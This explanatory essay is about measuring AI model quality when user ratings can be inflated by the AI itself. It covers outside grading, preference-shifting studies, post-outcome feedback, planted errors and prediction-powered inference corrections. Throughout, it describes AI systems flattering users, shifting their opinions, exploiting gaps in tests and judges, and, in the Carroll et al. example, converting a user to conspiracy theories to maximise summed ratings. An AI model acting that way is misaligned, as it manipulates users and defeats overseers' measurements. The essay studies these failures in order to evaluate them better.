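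Sandwiching requires somebody who knows more than the AI, and such people are becoming harder to find in some fields. In mathematics, software can take their place. Anthropic reports that Claude's latest models wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours in a form that a computer can check. A confident tone doesn't affect the result of that check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but reading one statement is much easier than checking a long proof. Most work that people do with AI, such as planning a project or advising a patient, has no equivalent check.

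### Which Goodhart failures an outside grade removes

Flattery, reassurance and an agreeable manner can't sway an outside grader who never sees the conversation. Training an assistant on outside grades alone also doesn't reward it for learning which users are easy to influence. If the developer still trains on users' ratings and collects outside grades only for a report, that reward remains, and the report only shows its effects.

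Influence through the work itself is weaker with outside graders but still present. In the earlier example of choosing between assistants, influence on users had a variance of 2, and a one-point lead in users' ratings predicted a lead of only about 0.33 points in quality. The table shows the equivalent figures for outside graders, again with a variance of 1 for quality and 1 for the noise in a single grade.

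| Expected lead in quality for a one-point lead in score | One outside grade | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| No influence on the grader | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Influence through the work, with variance 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In this example, one outside grade is more informative than a million user ratings. However, an evaluator can afford only a few experts, so noise matters more than before, and therefore so does the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

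Outside grading also introduces new failures. An assistant can memorise answers, exploit gaps in the tests, or learn to satisfy a written list of criteria while neglecting whatever the list leaves out. The causal form of Goodhart's law appears when a developer notices that highly graded reports have more headings and tells the assistant to add them. In the adversarial form, training on an AI judge's scores rewards whatever that judge overvalues. These failures exploit weaknesses in the grader rather than in the user's judgment, so users may notice some of them first, for example when code passes every test but doesn't do what they asked for.

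Finally, an outside grader may miss much of what makes the work good. In the earlier model of an assistant that divides its effort between quality and influence, missing those improvements can cancel out the benefit of being hard to influence. For example, a user might notice every improvement in quality (w = 1) but be easily influenced (b = 2), while an outsider is four times harder to influence (b = 0.5) but notices only a quarter of any improvement (w = 0.25). The assistant's best choice depends only on the ratio of wa to b. With a = 1, that ratio is one to two in both cases, so training on either person's grades raises quality by 0.45. If the outsider noticed every improvement, quality would rise by 0.89.

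## When the user is the rightful judge

Every outsider may miss most of what makes some work good. Suppose someone uses an assistant to write a letter to an old friend, reads the result and says it is exactly right. A panel of experts probably couldn't know anything about the letter that its writer doesn't.

The argument against calling such a rating circular has four steps:

1. For some tasks, good work is work that serves the user's aims.
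2. The user knows those aims better than anyone else.
3. The user's rating expresses how well the work serves them.
4. So for these tasks the rating is the standard of quality, and not a substitute for it.

If the user is the rightful judge, the score equals true quality by definition and influence on the judge is zero. Goodhart's law doesn't apply either, because the measure and the goal are the same.

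The argument for letting the user judge is most convincing for a private letter, the design of one's own room or a poem written for pleasure. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that even among readers with no stake in a text, different groups consistently value different features of stories. It suggests that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. If strangers disagree about what is good, there is little reason to prefer a stranger's taste to the user's.

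The argument fails for a tax return, a dose of medicine or a mathematical proof. A user may be delighted with a return that claims a large refund, but the law determines whether the claim is valid. The user's aim is a correct return, so an evaluator can accept the first premise and still need to consult tax law.

### Testing the premises

Many tasks mix taste with fact. Someone furnishing a bedroom is the authority on its colour, but not on whether the wardrobe door will hit the bed. If they rate the whole design before the furniture arrives, their rating combines a judgment of taste, which is theirs to make, with a guess about whether the furniture will fit.

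Users can also know what they want without being able to tell whether the work achieves it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model agreed more with the writer's account of events and offered fewer alternative interpretations when told to reply as a close friend, and did the reverse when told to reply as a therapist. In cases where two clinically trained raters both found this kind of agreement, a majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time, and lay raters judged the two styles about equally helpful. A user who wanted to understand a quarrel could therefore be content with a reply that only confirmed their first impression. But the raters hadn't written the posts, and the people who wrote them may have known that their accounts were fair.

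The third premise is that one rating can express everything the user wants. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked.

Compared with people who wrote without AI, the 27 who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied. Their essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy users may have cared less or had weaker opinions. Still, they could report the loss when asked about their voice, though their overall satisfaction didn't reflect it.

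A rating can also record a passing reaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away. In their model, an impulsive self reacts to the latest item and a reflective self decides what the person really wants.

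Suppose someone wants to watch ten videos on average before stopping. Each is worth 2 points to the reflective self, and the time spent on any video subtracts 1 point. Once the person has had enough, each video still tempts them into another with probability p, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average.

| Chance of temptation | Videos watched | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
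| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 29 | −9 |

If a platform measured satisfaction by viewing time, its results would improve steadily until the person quit the site. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled engagement rather than ratings, and stopping to rate something probably involves more reflection than watching another video. But a thumbs-up given seconds after a pleasing reply may not involve much more, and it comes too early to reflect the kind of regret that lowered some Claude users' ratings.

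### When the AI changes the aims

Even a considered rating is hard to interpret if the assistant has changed what the user wants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side.

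People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Haste doesn't explain all of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the effect on the posts remained among people who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their likely views, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

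The experiment covered one topic, used a strongly slanted assistant, and didn't test whether the change lasted. The researchers also didn't measure opinions beforehand, though random assignment makes the groups comparable. A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

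Neither study asked people how well their text expressed their views. Anyone who answered that question would have been comparing the text with an opinion the assistant had helped to form.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a simple example of how a user's ratings can reward an AI for influencing him. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings sum to zero after two theories and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises the sum will convert him if it has at least three turns, even though he didn't want this at the start.

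### Two speeches with five stars

Suppose Ruth has to give a speech at a colleague's retirement party. She likes short, dry stories. One assistant studies her old speeches and writes a new one in the same style. Another writes its usual uplifting speech, which Ruth dislikes. This assistant tells her that audiences find dry humour cold, and it praises the passages she doubts. After half an hour, she prefers its style to her own. Ruth would give her speech five stars whichever assistant she used.

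Both assistants are realistic. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), expert readers found that models could pick up an author's voice after training on all of that author's work. The stock style is familiar too. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users produced essays that were close to one another in meaning and far from essays people wrote alone.

An evaluator could judge the speeches by at least four standards:

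| Standard | Speech in Ruth's style | Stock speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's taste before the session | Good | Poor |
| Ruth's taste after the session | Good | Good |
| Ruth's taste if she had all the relevant information | Probably good | Depends partly on whether audiences do find dry humour cold |
| Ruth's judgment a month later | Probably good | Depends on whether her new taste lasts |

Suppose Ruth gives the stock speech five stars but would originally have given it two. By her earlier taste, two of those stars reflect the speech's quality and three reflect the assistant's influence, whereas by her later taste all five reflect quality. The evaluator can't determine from the rating which standard to use.

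If an assistant is judged by the user's earlier taste, every change of mind counts as damage. Had the assistant pointed out that guests who had never met the colleague wouldn't understand Ruth's stories, it could have been marked down for good advice. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging this way can lock people into their old preferences and make them unhappy. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he achieved it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

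Judging by the user's later taste has the opposite fault, because the user will approve of any influence that succeeded in changing that taste. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. In one example, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses the risks of refusing, declines if the doctor recommends against it and stresses the risks of operating, and is equally content either way. Sunstein accepts that Thomas's verdict can't show which advice was better, and would look at his welfare directly or at what informed people choose. The verdict is still of some use for ruling out advice that Thomas came to resent.

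With full information, Ruth could learn whether the claim about audiences was true, but somebody would still have to decide which information is relevant, and on a question of taste she may have no settled preference for it to reveal. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* objects to a similar standard because people often construct their preferences when they face a choice. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, the economist Robert Sugden calls the idea of such hidden preferences "psychologically ungrounded".

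Waiting a month gives the assistant's influence time to fade, as most of the political persuasion described earlier did over a longer period. Ruth will also have given the speech and seen how people reacted. But she may have used the same assistant every day since, or grown fond of a mediocre speech because the party went well. A lasting change also isn't necessarily an improvement.

Carroll and colleagues propose accepting an AI's influence only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by their own preferences, as without the AI. This avoids choosing between the person's earlier and later selves. The speech in Ruth's style passes this test if it is better than what she would have written alone, and the stock speech fails if the earlier Ruth would have preferred her own. But the test is so cautious that it could rule out a teacher who gets a reluctant student to love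 poetry, and they acknowledge that in many settings it would not allow the AI to do anything.

### When the outsider is wrong

An outside grader could make the opposite mistake and mark down the speech in Ruth's style for lacking warmth. Cost and disagreement limit expert grading, and outsiders also often don't know what the user needed.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader. It did well on automated tests with simulated users, but interviews with 21 real users revealed nine kinds of error that those tests had missed, such as overstating what a user already knew. AI judges never predicted the users' satisfaction better than a rule that always guessed the most common answer.

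People also struggle to judge on someone else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers from the perspective of a user unlike themselves. They agreed on only 40% of comparisons for personalised requests, though the sample was very small and some annotators admitted to skimming long answers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

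An evaluator who tries to remove the AI's influence from a user's ratings can also remove the effect of useful teaching. If an assistant teaches Ruth why a story needs a pause before its ending, she will rate her next speech differently. An evaluator who treated that difference as contamination would penalise the assistant for teaching her.

### Helping someone see better

One test for telling help from mere influence is whether the assistant serves an aim the user already has. Sunstein's example is a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. By this test, warning Ruth that guests won't follow a story is help, while persuading her that she should want to be uplifting is not. The distinction is less clear for creative work, where the style may be part of the aim.

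How the influence works also matters. *Misconceptions about nudges* distinguishes educative nudges, such as warnings and calorie labels, from those that work without informing anyone, such as rearranging a cafeteria. The co-writing experiments suggest that AI suggestions work partly in each way. In the follow-up, suggestions moved people more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as static text, so the content of the arguments can't explain the whole effect. Jakesch and colleagues also found that the slant affected posts from the first sentence, instead of growing as the arguments accumulated. Telling people about the bias may not be enough to fix this, because warnings before or after writing didn't reduce its effect.

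Better understanding should also help the user find faults in the assistant's work. If Ruth has learned what makes a speech easy to follow, she can reject the assistant's next draft for being confusing. She will probably approve even a confusing draft if she has only learned to like the assistant's style.

An assistant's explanations are informative to the extent that they lead users to approve good work more often than bad. Suppose half of its speeches suit their users, and 90% of users approve the suitable ones after reading its explanations. If 20% also approve the unsuitable ones, an approved speech has an 82% chance of being suitable. If 85% do, the chance is only 51%, barely above the 50% chance before anyone rated it. To calculate these figures, the evaluator needs a way to tell which speeches are suitable, and so still has to choose between Ruth's earlier taste, her later taste and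 the other standards.

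## Using user scores without letting them grade themselves

Evaluators usually can't afford to check every session against their chosen standard of quality. Users' scores are cheap to collect and contain some information, so few evaluators will want to discard them. They can keep the scores and add outside information, either by changing who judges and when, or by measuring how far users' scores are from the truth.

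### Changing who judges, and when

The simplest change is to have someone else grade the work. Two programmers could each build a payment form with the assistant and then grade each other's. The grader hasn't heard the assistant's reassurances about that form, but may not know what the other programmer needed. A short brief helps, provided the programmer writes it before the session so that the assistant can't influence it.

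This takes up a second person's time and gives both people new motives. Manheim warns that people whose colleagues rate them may curry favour or try to look more productive than they are, and may turn on each other if they compete for the same rewards. If both programmers use the same assistant, they may also have picked up the same wrong idea of what a good form looks like.

When no second person is available, the user can at least grade in stages, like the heart-failure panel, once before reading the assistant's summary and once after. Suppose 30 users reject their forms at first but approve them after reading the summary, and an outside grader then checks those forms. If 24 of the forms work, the summaries mostly corrected mistaken doubts, but if only 9 work, they mostly led users to drop justified ones.

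The extra question takes seconds, but some users will click anything to get past it. It also helps little after a long conversation in which the assistant has explained itself throughout.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop through a chatbot and rate the service twice. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They gave the first rating after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the study counted returns as regret.

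Participants used one of two versions of a small Llama model. Both had learned from the feedback of a larger model that played the customer. For one version, the larger model gave its feedback before learning how the purchase turned out, and for the other, it gave its feedback afterwards.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
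| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A company that compared the chatbots by first ratings would have seen almost no difference between them.

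These shoppers learned the outcome at once, and it was unambiguous. A payment form may take months to fail, and by then many users won't answer a survey about it. In 0.048% of ordinary Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. As with thumbs-up ratings, a later question would probably identify more of the second group, who often regretted what they had done.

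Waiting for real consequences would also slow training, and bad advice could harm people. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model during training to simulate the outcome of each purchase. The simulator isn't given what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't get a better simulated outcome by exaggerating, even if the simulator sometimes makes mistakes. But the simulated shop had a table of every product's true features. Simulating what happens after a programmer accepts a payment form would require knowing whether the form works, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out.

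### Planting errors and withholding help

An evaluator can test users' judgment by planting errors. Suppose a company plants 50 faults in code that the assistant presents with its usual confidence, and users catch 30, or 60%. If users also report 90 real faults in the same code, it probably contained about 90/0.6 = 150 real faults, of which they missed about 60.

This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If users catch only 30% of real faults, there were 300 and they missed 210. The test also needs some code known to be sound, because a user who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. Somebody has to remove the planted faults before they do damage, which rules out planting them in medical advice that a patient might follow straight away. Users who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. That is good for the code, but it makes their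 catch rate a poor guide to how other users behave.

Planted errors don't measure how much the AI helps, but an evaluator can measure that by randomly withholding the AI on some tasks, as METR did in its trials with programmers. The comparison still needs a measure of the result that doesn't come from the users. If they rate their own work, the AI can influence their ratings on the tasks where it was available.

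METR's second trial showed how this design can fail, because programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. They might object less to losing the AI on one task in 20 than on half of them. But with 1,000 equally variable tasks, the standard error of the comparison would be 2.3 times as large as with an even split.

### Correcting 10,000 verdicts with 200 audits

Suppose users approve 82% of 10,000 sessions. The evaluator picks 200 sessions at random and pays a reliable external grader to decide whether each result was good.

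| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approved | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| User rejected | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Users approved 80% of the audited sessions, but only 60% were good, so approval overstates quality by 20 points. Subtracting those 20 points from the overall approval rate of 82% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

This is a simple case of a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a large number of cheap predictions from a machine-learning model. Here users' verdicts take the place of the predictions. Let f be 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the result is good and 0 otherwise. With N sessions in total and n audits,

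estimate = (average of f over all N sessions) − (average of f − Y over the n audits)

The second term is the average error in users' verdicts, whatever caused it, so it removes the AI's average influence on those verdicts without anyone measuring that influence separately.

The standard error is

√(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

In the audit, f − Y is 1 in the 48 sessions where users approved bad work, −1 in the 8 where they rejected good work, and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.2, so its variance is 56/200 − 0.2² = 0.24. The variance of f over all sessions is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. This gives

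√(0.24/200 + 0.148/10,000) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. (The formula treats the audited sessions as separate from the 10,000, which makes a negligible difference here.)

The audit alone would have given an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), which is also 3.5 points. The 10,000 ratings therefore added no precision.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains when this happens. If the audit covers only a small share of the sessions, the correction beats the audit alone only when the covariance of Y and f is more than half the variance of f. For yes-or-no verdicts, that means approved work must be over 50 percentage points more likely to be good than rejected work. Here, 70% of approved work (112/160) and 20% of rejected work (8/40) was good, a gap of exactly 50 points.

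A later version of the method, from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, gives the ratings an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = (average of Y in the audit) + λ × (average of f over all sessions − average of f in the audit)

A weight of 0 ignores the ratings, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The most precise choice is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

In the audit, the covariance is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.08 and the variance of f is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the best weight is about 0.49. Rounding it to one half gives 60 + 0.5 × (82 − 80) = 61%. The variance of Y − 0.5f is 0.20, so the standard error is

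√(0.20/200 + 0.25 × 0.148/10,000) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The ratings are now worth about 40 extra audits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 67%. An evaluator who took approval as the truth would have reported 82%, give or take less than a point, which is very precise and about 20 points too high.

More discerning users would save the evaluator more work. If 90% of approved work and 10% of rejected work were good, the best weight would cut the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that AI judges' corrected scores are more precise than human grading alone only under certain conditions.

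The same calculation can be used to plan how many audits to run. To reduce the standard error to 2 points in the original example, an evaluator would need 600 audits without the ratings and about 500 with them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas for this calculation and warns that people who treat predictions as the truth will plan too few careful measurements.

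### A random audit by a sound grader

The correction works only if the audited sessions are a random sample. Suppose the auditors skip very long code changes, which make up a quarter of all sessions. Users approve long and short changes equally often, but only 30% of the long ones are good, compared with 70% of the others. The true rate is still 60%, but the auditors will find that 70% of the changes they check are good, and the corrected estimate will be 72%.

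Auditing long changes less often is fine if the evaluator knows the chance that each change is audited and gives those audits more weight. It is harder to correct for users refusing to share sessions they are embarrassed about, because the chance of an audit then depends on the result. When Song and colleagues tried this kind of selection on housing data, every method gave biased answers, including the one that used only the checked cases.

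The grader also has to be accurate. If the assistant's summaries persuade the grader to pass 12 of the 48 bad results that users approved, the audit will show 66% quality and the corrected estimate will rise to 68%. The standard error will barely change, so it won't reveal the mistake.

### Why the correction expires

The 20-point correction applies only to the version of the assistant that the evaluator audited. Suppose the developer retrains it on users' scores, and approval rises from 82% to 90% while the share of good results stays at 60%. The old correction now gives 90 − 20 = 70%, so the evaluator reports an eight-point improvement that never happened. Half weight reduces the error but still gives 65%. A new audit would show that approval now overstates quality by 30 points.

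In Liang and colleagues' simulated shops, this gap grew during training on immediate feedback, as satisfaction rose steadily and the value of customers' decisions fell, eventually below zero. Their human study shows that a correction for one model can transfer badly to another. Learning the outcome lowered the average rating by 1.09 points for one chatbot and raised it by 0.02 for the other. People's first ratings correlated significantly with the value of their decisions only for the chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome, so the best weight for the ratings would also differ between the two chatbots.

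The evaluator therefore has to repeat the audit whenever the assistant changes significantly, which can take a lot of time. At half an hour per session, 200 audits take 100 hours. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need 20 graders working around the clock to audit every version. It could instead audit a few sessions every day and give recent ones more weight, but the estimate would then mix several versions.

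If a developer also trains on the audit results because they are the best data available, the assistant can learn whatever the auditors overvalue, and the audit begins to fail as the ratings did. Song and colleagues warn of a related mistake called double-dipping, which means using the same cases to train a prediction model and then to correct its errors. This makes the errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow.

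One solution is to reserve some audits, scored by different graders, that nobody uses for training. Manheim notes that secret measures work best when used once and then replaced, because people gradually infer them from the rewards. Choosing between versions by their audit scores also weakens the protection. If a developer audits ten equally good versions with 200 sessions each and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 5 points too high, so that version needs a fresh audit.

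### Ratings as an alarm

A developer can also treat user scores only as an alarm, without training on them or using them to pick the highest-scoring version. A sudden fall prompts an investigation, but the assistant has no incentive to inflate its ratings because a rise isn't rewarded. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued after the GPT-4o update that training on thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

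This means giving up a training signal that covers far more situations than paid graders can. A score used as an alarm can also become a target. Manheim describes how airlines began scheduling crews close to the legal limit on working hours after regulators set one. If a company requires 4.2 stars for release and a new version gets 4.1, its developers will probably adjust it until it passes, and making it friendlier may be quicker than making it better.

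An alarm that depends on unhappy users won't detect harms that users like. Adding regular audits helps, because the developer can then also investigate when approval rises but audited quality doesn't.

### Developers' announcements and measurements

Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions, then checks it against benchmarks before release. This is a sensible point to add outside information, but small losses could accumulate across releases. If each version were 0.1 points worse than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but at one release every five hours the loss would reach 5 points in about ten days. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch this.

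Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often as agents take on longer tasks, but they expect the feedback to be clearer because users will be judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Cursor is adapting its training to use this feedback. A complete payment form is easier to test than one edit to it. But users who return after several hours will have seen less of the work and may rely more on the agent's account of it.

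After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests and let testers' judgments block a release. In May 2025, it also planned to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test. These volunteers could find faults, but they wouldn't be a random sample of users. In August, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Sharma and colleagues have similarly proposed that preference models explicitly reward replies that leave users better able to judge and act for themselves. None of these plans and process changes came with a measured effect.

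OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from training in which OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The second result matters more because it shows that the improvement extended beyond the test messages.

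But the sycophancy check had become a training target. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, praises the reduction in blatant flattery but raises the concern that this kind of training will eventually teach models flattery that people don't notice. OpenAI's figures can't rule that out, because a grader that overlooks subtle flattery in training may overlook it in testing too. Graders not used in training would be a better check, especially people like the clinically trained raters in Chi and colleagues' study, who noticed one-sided agreement that lay raters often missed.

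According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts for a later update on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. Neither this figure nor the sycophancy results come with users' ratings of the same replies, so they don't show how much users' ratings still overstate ChatGPT's quality.
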